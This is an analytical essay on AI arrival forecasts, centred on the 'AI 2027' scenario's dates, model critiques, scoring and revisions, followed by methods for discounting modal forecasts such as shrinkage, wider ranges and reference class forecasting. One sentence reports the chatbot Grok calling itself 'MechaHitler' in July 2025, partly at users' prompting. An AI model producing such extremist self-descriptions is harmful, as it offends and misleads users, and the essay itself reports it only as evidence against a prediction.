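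Lifland's most likely year for AGI was 2027, but he may have given that year only about a 10 percent chance. This estimate assumes that his forecast had the same lognormal shape as the engineer's forecast at the start of this report, with a mode in mid-2027 and a median in mid-2031. Under the same assumption, he gave AGI about a 21 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. This fits his co-author Scott Alexander's advice in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

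The authors chose 2027 partly because of when they wrote the draft. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began it in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 only about two months before publication. Rewriting a nearly finished story would have been a lot of work, and he still considered 2027 the most likely year. The other authors deferred to him on the date because he led the project and they found 2027 plausible.

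### Is the mode misleading?

Some readers objected that the authors should have set the story around 2029 or 2030, between their median forecasts. Most people will assume that a year in a title is the date the authors expect. If 2027 passes without AI taking over AI research, they may dismiss the rest of the argument too.

News outlets misread the date. The AI Futures Project, the authors' organization, complained that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Several articles also presented the default date on the group's forecasting website as Kokotajlo's, though it used Lifland's settings. But the group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

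The authors reply that they stated their uncertainty several times. They consider a mode a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the forecaster is open about it. They also thought it important to tell people that AI could transform the world very soon, even if it probably would not happen that fast, because a danger with a 20 percent chance of arriving within three years deserves attention now.

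The year 2027 easily passes the percentile test for Kokotajlo but only barely for Lifland, who on the lognormal estimate gave AGI about a 16 percent chance of arriving by the middle of that year. Early warning is a good reason to publish a fast scenario, but it doesn't require calling the year most likely. The authors could have avoided much of the confusion by printing their probabilities next to the title.

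### The model behind the dates

The authors also published a forecasting model with two variants. One extended METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added time for abilities that such tests miss. The variants' median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human programmers, were 2027 and 2028.

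The Substack writer Titotal published a detailed critique of this model. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the critique as high-quality and noted that Titotal had shared the code and let the authors respond first. Another critic objected that the model's dates hardly depended on how capable AI already was.

The cause is an assumption that each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. If today's AI could handle only tasks a thousand times shorter than it can now, it would need about ten more doublings but would reach the same goal only 11 months later. With a steady 5 months per doubling, it would get there 50 months later. In the accelerating version, any number of doublings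 takes less than 50 months in total, because 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on adds up to 50.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the model that replaced this one, defends the acceleration. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the curve must rise to infinity at some point. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but not necessarily in the next few years. One of the authors also replied to the critic who had raised the objection, pointing out that the medians in the critic's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, which suggests that the starting point does matter.

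Other critics pointed out that several very different curves fit the same few data points. The model therefore gave readers who doubted that AI would soon start improving itself rapidly little reason to change their minds. The authors called their forecast the best available and challenged others to do better, but the best available forecast can still be poor.

The criticism led to a corrected version of the model, in which the medians for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030 and the chance of one by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25 to 40 percent. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the corrections.

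### How the 2025 predictions scored

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), AI 2027 authors Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved in 2025 compared with the scenario. A score of 50 percent means that it moved half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65 percent, so a year of real progress covered roughly the same ground as eight months of the scenario.

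The figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead, to keep computing power from dominating, and got between 58 and 66 percent. They preferred this less flattering method and published the individual scores, whereas forecasters usually grade themselves generously.

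At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. In July 2026 they raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent, which by simple division would put the leap between about August 2027 and December 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August revision, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

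They found most of the descriptive predictions accurate. As predicted, companies launched AI agents in 2025 that could book trips, but few people used them, and specialized coding agents spread much faster. They underestimated how close the race would be. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind it, but the leading American companies were actually at most about two months apart. AI also helped with coding much more than with other parts of research.

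A few of these predictions deserve little credit. Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it, and called it an easy prediction. "AI 2027" also predicted that AI products would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which may count against that prediction, though users had partly prompted the remark.

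The most serious objection concerns uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies. The blog Second Thoughts noted that uplift had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate. It argued that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in real work. Uplift matters because everything the scenario predicts for 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research.

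The AI Futures Project replied that the 17 percent was arguably too harsh. Its forecast had started from too high an estimate of uplift in early 2025, because METR had not yet published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By late 2025, uplift had reached roughly the level the forecast had assumed for the start of the year. The wrong starting estimate was still an error in the forecast. The project also noted that AI companies' revenue, which was 80 percent of the prediction in February, had since passed it.

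### An earlier test

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is the best evidence that he can write this kind of scenario, because its technical claims mostly held up. He and his co-authors credit it with anticipating, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, both the practice of giving a model more computation while it answers and broad American restrictions on chip exports, though they acknowledge that it got many things wrong. Alexander thought it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years.

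Kokotajlo and his colleagues made these judgments and chose which successes to list. Still, few people in 2021 were predicting export controls on AI chips, so some of the credit is deserved.

The earlier scenario was also an easier forecast because it mostly continued existing trends and followed their effects on society. "AI 2027" does the same for about two years and then describes AI improving itself, for which there is no past record to extend. The methods also differed. Kokotajlo has said that he wrote the earlier scenario almost entirely from intuition. In late 2025 he trusted a model over his intuition, which was that full automation of coding was at most five years away, and moved his dates back.

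### The revisions

The authors' median dates for AGI moved as follows, according to their own record.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Much of the change at the end of 2025 came from the new forecasting model. It starts from METR's trend in task lengths and estimates how long a task AI must handle before it can replace all of a company's programmers. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in computing power, which pushes it back, and for AI speeding up its own development, which brings it forward. The authors decided they had overestimated that speedup in the years before AI can do all the coding. This moved their median for full coding automation back by about 3 to 5 years, and they said improving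 the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

A few months later, the forecast dates began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In July, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presented a new scenario recommending that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. In August the group again moved its dates slightly earlier and said it felt "somewhat more confident".

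METR then estimated in a report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which matches 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8). By that estimate, progress was about five months ahead of "AI 2027" on almost the same measure that had lagged furthest behind in February.

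All the update's authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The authors give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2028.

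| Method | Estimated arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Their existing model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

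These estimates are less independent than they look, because they all extend the same recent acceleration, and Anthropic is the main source of evidence for that acceleration. The first estimate, February, is the weakest because it comes from a few unusual runs of a model the authors think was wrong. Even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November.

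METR's estimate is also very uncertain. Its staff would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration in each case, its contribution was between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The lower figure matches the one the authors use for May 2026, which would mean no gain since then.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought many of them should have changed their views months earlier, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration themselves.

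### What the swings say about the dates

A large change in a forecast doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was bad, since good forecasters respond to new evidence. In December 2025 Lifland gave full coding automation a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, so his probability of AGI before 2028 can't have been much higher. If it was 12 percent, the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster would later raise it to 35 percent or more is at most about one in three (0.12 divided by 0.35), so a rise of that size is unremarkable.

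The model gave the current speedup a probability of less than 4 percent, which is stronger evidence of a mistake. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They had felt more confident in August and were badly surprised in November, which suggests that improving a model can increase its authors' confidence faster than its accuracy.

A single assumption can also move such dates by decades. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report had a median of 2050 for AGI. According to Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its largest error was assuming that AI methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

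The direction of past changes did not predict the direction of the next one. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026, by about three and a half years in total. The passage of time explains some of that, since a median can reasonably move later as years pass without AGI. Anyone who assumed in January 2026 that the dates would keep moving later would have been wrong within months. Planners who corrected EIA's forecasts for their past bias made a similar mistake.

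The authors' ranges have needed less revision than their central dates. In December 2025, Lifland's median for full coding automation was mid-2032, but his 80 percent range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. An arrival next year would be near the early end of that range. A range that wide is hard to plan around, but it represents his beliefs much better than the median does. Anyone who treated one of the group's central dates as accurate to within a year or two would have had to change plans repeatedly.

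The authors also have a reason to favor early dates. They want governments and companies to pause the most advanced AI development, and a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 makes a pause seem more urgent. But they moved their dates later throughout 2025, even though this weakened their case, and published their reasons each time.

The scenario's main claim is still unresolved. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted in February 2026 that it would be hard to know by the end of the year whether AI would begin to take over its own development in 2027, and they were right. In the story, OpenBrain automates its coding early in 2027, so the first serious test is months away. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development before then, the November forecast will become untestable, because it assumes they won't. The original scenario could still be scored, since it has a date and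 describes what the governments and companies do.

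## How much should a modal AI forecast be discounted?

Someone who doubts a modal forecast can lower its probability, widen the range of dates around it, or move the date. These corrections can have opposite effects, since widening the range makes a very early arrival more likely, while moving the date later makes it less likely. The forecast dates from "AI 2027" moved later for a year and then earlier again, and a reader could not have used a standard correction to decide how to adjust any of them.

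### Lowering the probability

The simplest correction mixes the forecaster's probability with a guess that treats every outcome as equally likely:

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)/K

Here p is the stated probability of the modal outcome, K is the number of possible outcomes and p′ is the corrected probability. The weight λ (lambda) is how much to trust the forecaster. At λ = 1 the forecast stays as it is, and at λ = 0 every outcome gets the same probability, 1/K. If a forecaster gives one of ten outcomes a 40 percent chance and λ is 0.5, the corrected chance is 25 percent.

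A planner can work out λ from any record that has both a stated confidence and a hit rate, h, by setting p′ equal to h:

λ = (h − 1/K)/(p − 1/K)

*Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that economists in the Philadelphia survey were 53 percent confident and right 23 percent of the time. If they were choosing among ten ranges, λ is (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.53 − 0.10), or 0.30. With six ranges it is 0.17, and with twenty it is 0.38. With four ranges the formula gives a negative λ, because random picks would have been right 25 percent of the time, more often than the economists.

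The table applies each record's λ to the same forecast, a 40 percent chance for one of ten outcomes. K is 2 for the tournament volunteers and the Canadian analysts because their questions were mostly or entirely yes-or-no.

| Record used to fit λ | λ | The 40% forecast becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists, six ranges | 0.17 | 15% |
| Economists, ten ranges | 0.30 | 19% |
| Economists, twenty ranges | 0.38 | 21% |
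| Tournament volunteers | 0.86 | 36% |
| Tournament volunteers, trained and in teams | 0.95 | 39% |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 1.2 | 46% |

The adjusted forecast depends far more on the choice of track record than on the choice of K. Using the volunteers' record from Moore and colleagues barely changes the forecast, while using the underconfident Canadian analysts' record raises it.

A single λ doesn't fit even one forecasting record. When the economists put all their probability on one range, they were right about two-thirds of the time, but the formula gives 37 percent with ten ranges and λ at 0.30. A λ fitted to the average gap therefore discounts their most confident forecasts too much, perhaps because they made many of those late in the year, when most of the data were already in.

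Arrival dates cause a further problem because they have no natural list of outcomes. Lifland may have given 2027 about a 10 percent chance of being the year AGI arrives. With λ at 0.30, that falls to 6.5 percent if the planner treats 2027 as one of twenty possible years, stays at 10 percent if she divides the future into ten periods, and rises to 17 percent if she divides it into five. Kokotajlo's 40 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 answers a yes-or-no question, so a skeptic who mechanically applied the formula with the same λ would move it toward 50 percent and get 47 percent, a higher chance than Kokotajlo gave.

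For yes-or-no forecasts about inventions, the share of similar past predictions that came true makes more sense as a baseline than 1/K. That share was between a third and a half in most of the scored collections. If a company is 80 percent sure that a product will exist by a certain date and λ is 0.30, the corrected chance is 47 percent with a baseline of a third and 59 percent with a baseline of a half.

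A corrected probability is most useful for a decision with a clear threshold. A firm that can spend $1 million now to save $5 million if the forecast comes true should do so when the chance is above 20 percent. Four of the six results in the table are above 20 percent and two are below, so the firm has to decide which record its forecast resembles. If it would save $10 million, the threshold is 10 percent, and the firm should spend the money because all six results are above that.

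A forecast of the year an AI milestone will arrive is more like the economists' forecasts, while a yes-or-no forecast about the next few months is more like the volunteers' and needs only a small correction.

### Widening the range

A planner can instead keep the forecaster's median date but assume that she was too sure of it. The engineer's forecast for her new machine has a median wait of 4 years, a most likely wait of 2.1 years and a spread, s, of 0.8. Raising s to 1.2 lowers the chance of arrival in the one-year window around the old most likely date (1.6 to 2.6 years) from about 17 to 14 percent. It raises the chance of arrival within one year from about 4 to 12 percent, and the chance of a wait longer than ten years from about 13 to 22 percent.

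The lost probability goes to both ends of her distribution because the planner now thinks the engineer could be wrong by a larger factor in either direction. Her median stays the same, but her mean wait rises to 8.2 years and her most likely date moves earlier. Doubting a modal forecast therefore doesn't mean expecting a later date.

Past records can suggest how much to widen a forecast's range of uncertainty, though they differ on the amount. Del Negro's study of the Philadelphia survey, in Liberty Street Economics, divided the economists' squared errors by the variance they had stated. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was two to four, so their errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as they had allowed for. The estimates are rough, and the inflation data are compatible with no overconfidence.

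Company executives did worse. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market return forecasts that executives made over a ten-year period. The executives' 80 percent ranges contained the actual return only 36 percent of the time. Assuming a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80 percent of the time.

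| Spread of the engineer's forecast | Arrives within 1 year | Arrives in the old modal window | Takes over 10 years | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 0.8, as stated | 4% | 17% | 13% | 1.4–11 years |
| s = 1.2, 1.5 times wider | 12% | 14% | 22% | 0.9–19 years |
| s = 1.6, twice as wide | 19% | 11% | 28% | 0.5–31 years |
| s = 2.2, about 2.7 times wider | 26% | 8% | 34% | 0.2–67 years |

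The bottom row is hard to believe for most machines, because it gives a one in four chance of arrival within a year even though an engineer usually knows whether anyone has built a prototype. The planner should remove the dates she can rule out and spread their probability over the rest. If s is 1.2 and she can rule out the first year, the median moves from 4 to 4.8 years, and the chance of a wait longer than ten years rises to 25 percent. She can rule out much less for AI software, because its developers can release a new model within weeks of training it.

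*Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) shows that forecasters can get a reliable range by re-centering a forecast with the average of past errors and widening it with their spread, even if their model is wrong. But this works only if the quantity being forecast keeps behaving the same way over time, and the method was fairly robust only with more than 120 observations. AI forecasting meets neither condition. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for calibration, and no forecast of when AGI arrives has ever resolved.

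A planner can use a widened range to check whether her plan works at both ends. A school system that expects capable AI tutors in four years might run a small trial now, in case they arrive next year, and keep its teacher training, in case they take more than ten years. The planner doesn't need exact percentages for this, because both ends are too likely to ignore under any of the wider spreads.

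### Moving the date

Governments routinely add time to the estimated schedules of public projects. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, requires officials to increase estimated costs and durations at the outset to allow for optimism bias, the tendency to be too hopeful about one's own plans. It tells them to base the size of the increase on their organization's average past errors.

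Officials without such data can use generic percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 study of large public projects. The increase in estimated construction time starts at 4 percent for a standard building, 39 percent for an unusual one and 54 percent for equipment and development projects, including software. Officials can reduce it only by producing evidence that they have dealt with causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, a 28-month estimate for a specialist hospital rises by 39 percent to about 39 months. Steps such as hiring a proven contractor and surveying the site remove about a quarter of the increase, which brings the estimate down to about 36 months.

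Reference class forecasting is a more detailed version of the same idea. The planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, lists how far each one overran, and adds to her own estimate the overrun that matches the risk she will accept. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the approach in 1979, and the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a practical method. Flyvbjerg writes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. He says its first practical use was on cost estimates for British transport projects, including the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail line.

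The consultancy Oxford Global Projects collected data on project overruns for the UK transport ministry in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*. The table applies the median and 80th-percentile overruns to a project with a four-year schedule. One in five past projects overran by more than the 80th percentile.

| Class of past projects | Number | Median overrun | Four years becomes | 80th percentile | Four years becomes |
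| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 4.8 years | 61% | 6.4 years |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 4.4 years | 57% | 6.3 years |
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 0% | 4.0 years | 58% | 6.3 years |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 51% | 6.0 years | 140% | 9.6 years |

A British IT project planner would add nothing to her median estimate if she used the worldwide reference class, but two years if she used the British one. The British projects are more similar to hers, but there are only 36 of them, so only about seven lie above the 80th percentile. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough to be useful, far fewer than the 120 observations that Lee and Scholtes found they needed for a range.

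Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the method. Most of the comparisons they describe favor the method over conventional estimates. In a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, it was the most accurate method early on, but other statistical methods did better once the design was finished. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

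### Bias or skew?

Critics of the method say that overruns come mostly from complexity and plain error, and that estimators can be pessimistic as well as optimistic. If so, a planner needs a wider range of dates, because moving the date only corrects a steady bias.

Some apparent bias may also come from forecasting the mode. *The Green Book* defines a central estimate as the most likely value. Suppose that rail planners forecast the most likely duration and that true durations follow a lognormal distribution with s = 0.4. The median project will then overrun by exp(s²) − 1, or 17 percent, the average project by exp(1.5s²) − 1, or 27 percent, and one in five projects by more than 64 percent. The actual figures for rail were 20, 28 and 61 percent. Planners without any optimism bias could therefore have produced nearly the same overruns by forecasting the most likely duration. This doesn't prove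 that they did, and the road projects fit less well, but an average overrun is weak evidence of bias when the forecasts are modes.

A reader of a modal AI forecast should therefore first ask the forecaster for her median. That alone can move the date by years, though it only corrects the reader's misunderstanding. A planner who then adds an overrun measured from modal forecasts counts the skew twice, because that overrun already includes the gap between the mode and the median.

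Moving the date later also lowers the chance of early arrival, while widening the range raises it. If the planner lengthens the engineer's median wait by 54 percent and leaves s at 0.8, the chance of arrival within one year falls from 4 to 1 percent, whereas widening to s = 1.2 raises it to 12 percent. The chance of a wait longer than ten years rises either way, to 27 percent with the later date and 22 percent with the wider range. Either correction can therefore serve a planner worried about a long delay, but the choice matters for one worried about arrival within the next year.

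### Which past forecasts are AI forecasts like?

Adding a fixed delay to a forecast helps only if the forecast is wrong in the same direction as the old ones. Suppose past forecasts were 30 percent too early, so a planner stretches a ten-year forecast to 13 years. If forecasters have since become too cautious and the event takes seven years, the adjustment doubles the error from three years to six. The errors in EIA's energy forecasts reversed direction in this way, and AI forecasts haven't consistently erred in one direction either.

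| Class of past AI forecasts | Outcome | Correction it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading researchers on human-level AI, 1950s and 1960s | Decades later than forecast | Much later |
| Company leaders on their own products | Six months became six to 18, by Todd's estimate | Up to three times as long |
| "AI 2027" on progress in 2025 | 65% of the forecast pace, later revised to 70–90% | 11 to 54% longer |
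| Benchmark scores for 2025 | Two almost exact, two too low, one too high | Little or none |
| Benchmark scores, made in 2021 | Mostly reached well ahead of time | Earlier |
| Researchers on a famous mathematics problem | 29 years became less than two | Much earlier |

The "AI 2027" row shows how quickly such a correction can go out of date. In February 2026, its authors estimated that progress was running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which implied lengthening the remaining timetable by 54 percent, the same as the Treasury's figure for equipment and development. By August the implied extension had fallen to between 11 and 43 percent, and in November they estimated that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had projected by then.

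Choosing a reference class by its similarity to the new forecast is more useful than looking for one called "AI". A company's launch date for its own product is much like a construction schedule, since the forecaster controls the work, wants approval or investment, and has a record of earlier promises. A planner can apply the Green Book method to it directly, using that company's past delays. A benchmark forecast is more like a cost trend, because outsiders extend a measured series. A date for AGI fits neither class well, because it depends on many companies and there is no finished example from which to measure an overrun.

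The project data also leave out projects that were never finished, because an overrun can't be calculated without an opening date. Anyone using the data to forecast when an invention will arrive has to add a separate probability that it never will. In Mullins's collection, 44 percent of the predicted events had not happened when her team checked.

Flyvbjerg and others warn against "uniqueness bias", the belief that one's own project is too special to compare with others. AI forecasters are prone to it because they often expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology. But a reference class of all technology forecasts since 1950 would be too broad to be useful, because it would hide important differences, such as those between forecasts of benchmark scores and forecasts of astronaut hibernation. The planner should therefore calculate the correction from several plausible classes and see whether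 her decision changes.

### Arguments for a large discount, a small one and an earlier date

People who favor a large discount rely on the record of past forecasts. Only 36 percent of the long-range forecasts in Mullins's study came true roughly on time, most of the wars American planners prepared for didn't happen, and economists were right less than half as often as they expected. AI's effects on society also depend on more than technical progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the argument that adoption will be slow because regulators, liability rules, the need to reorganize companies and public opposition can all delay a technology, and because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy. Electricity, for example, produced no measurable productivity gains for decades.

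A low hit rate is a reason to discount a forecast only if it was presented as likely. Lifland gave the most likely year about a 10 percent chance, so a record in which 36 percent of forecasts came true is no reason to discount that forecast further. It is a strong reason to discount a newspaper's confident version of the same forecast. Most of the old forecasts also looked ten years or more ahead, and many were vague about what would count as success.

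Short horizons and measured trends are reasons for a small discount. Economists were overconfident in their longer-range forecasts but not in those less than a year ahead. Extrapolations of technology costs were nearly unbiased up to about ten years ahead, and forecasts of several 2025 benchmark scores were close. Forecasters can also extrapolate the length of research-like tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

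The weakness of this argument is that the measured quantity is often not the one that matters. The 2001 chip roadmap overshot badly on clock speeds despite having a long record of them to draw on. AI benchmarks have shorter records, since leading ones often become too easy within two years of release. Scores can also mislead about practical use. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. A small discount is therefore enough for a forecast of next year's score, but a forecast of what that score will lead to needs a larger one.

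The argument for an earlier date is that AI is now speeding up AI research, so a forecast based on the old pace will be too late. Lifland and his co-authors credited AI in November 2026 with making research 1.7 times faster. With that speedup, a milestone four years away at the old pace would be about 2.4 years away. If AI cannot speed up half of the work, because researchers must wait for chips or for experiments to finish, the milestone would be about 3.2 years away. If AI keeps getting better at research, both waits will be shorter.

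There are three replies. First, keeping up the same pace of progress may take ever more research effort, so automating more of the work may not speed it up. Second, most of the evidence comes from the AI companies, which have reasons to emphasize how much AI contributes. Third, many forecasts already include the speedup. Lifland told AXRP that "AI 2027" had AI making software progress about 1.5 times faster by early 2026, so anyone who moved the scenario's dates earlier for this reason would count the effect twice. The argument is strongest against forecasts that simply extend an old trend. It does justify earlier dates for those, but METR's estimate of the new pace is too uncertain to say how many months earlier.

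### Planning before the number is settled

Some decisions hardly depend on the discount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares AI planning with military planning for a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for without agreeing on its probability. It recommends drawing up a response for early AGI and deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. The two examples it suggests are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

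A planner can tie her corrections to such triggers, much as Treasury officials reduce an uplift when they remove a cause of delay. She might start with the wide range, then move her median earlier if outsiders confirm that research is running faster, or later if it stays at the old pace for a year. But if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, a trigger may come too late to start work that takes three years. She should begin such work before the trigger if she can accept that it may be wasted, and use the trigger only for steps she can take quickly.
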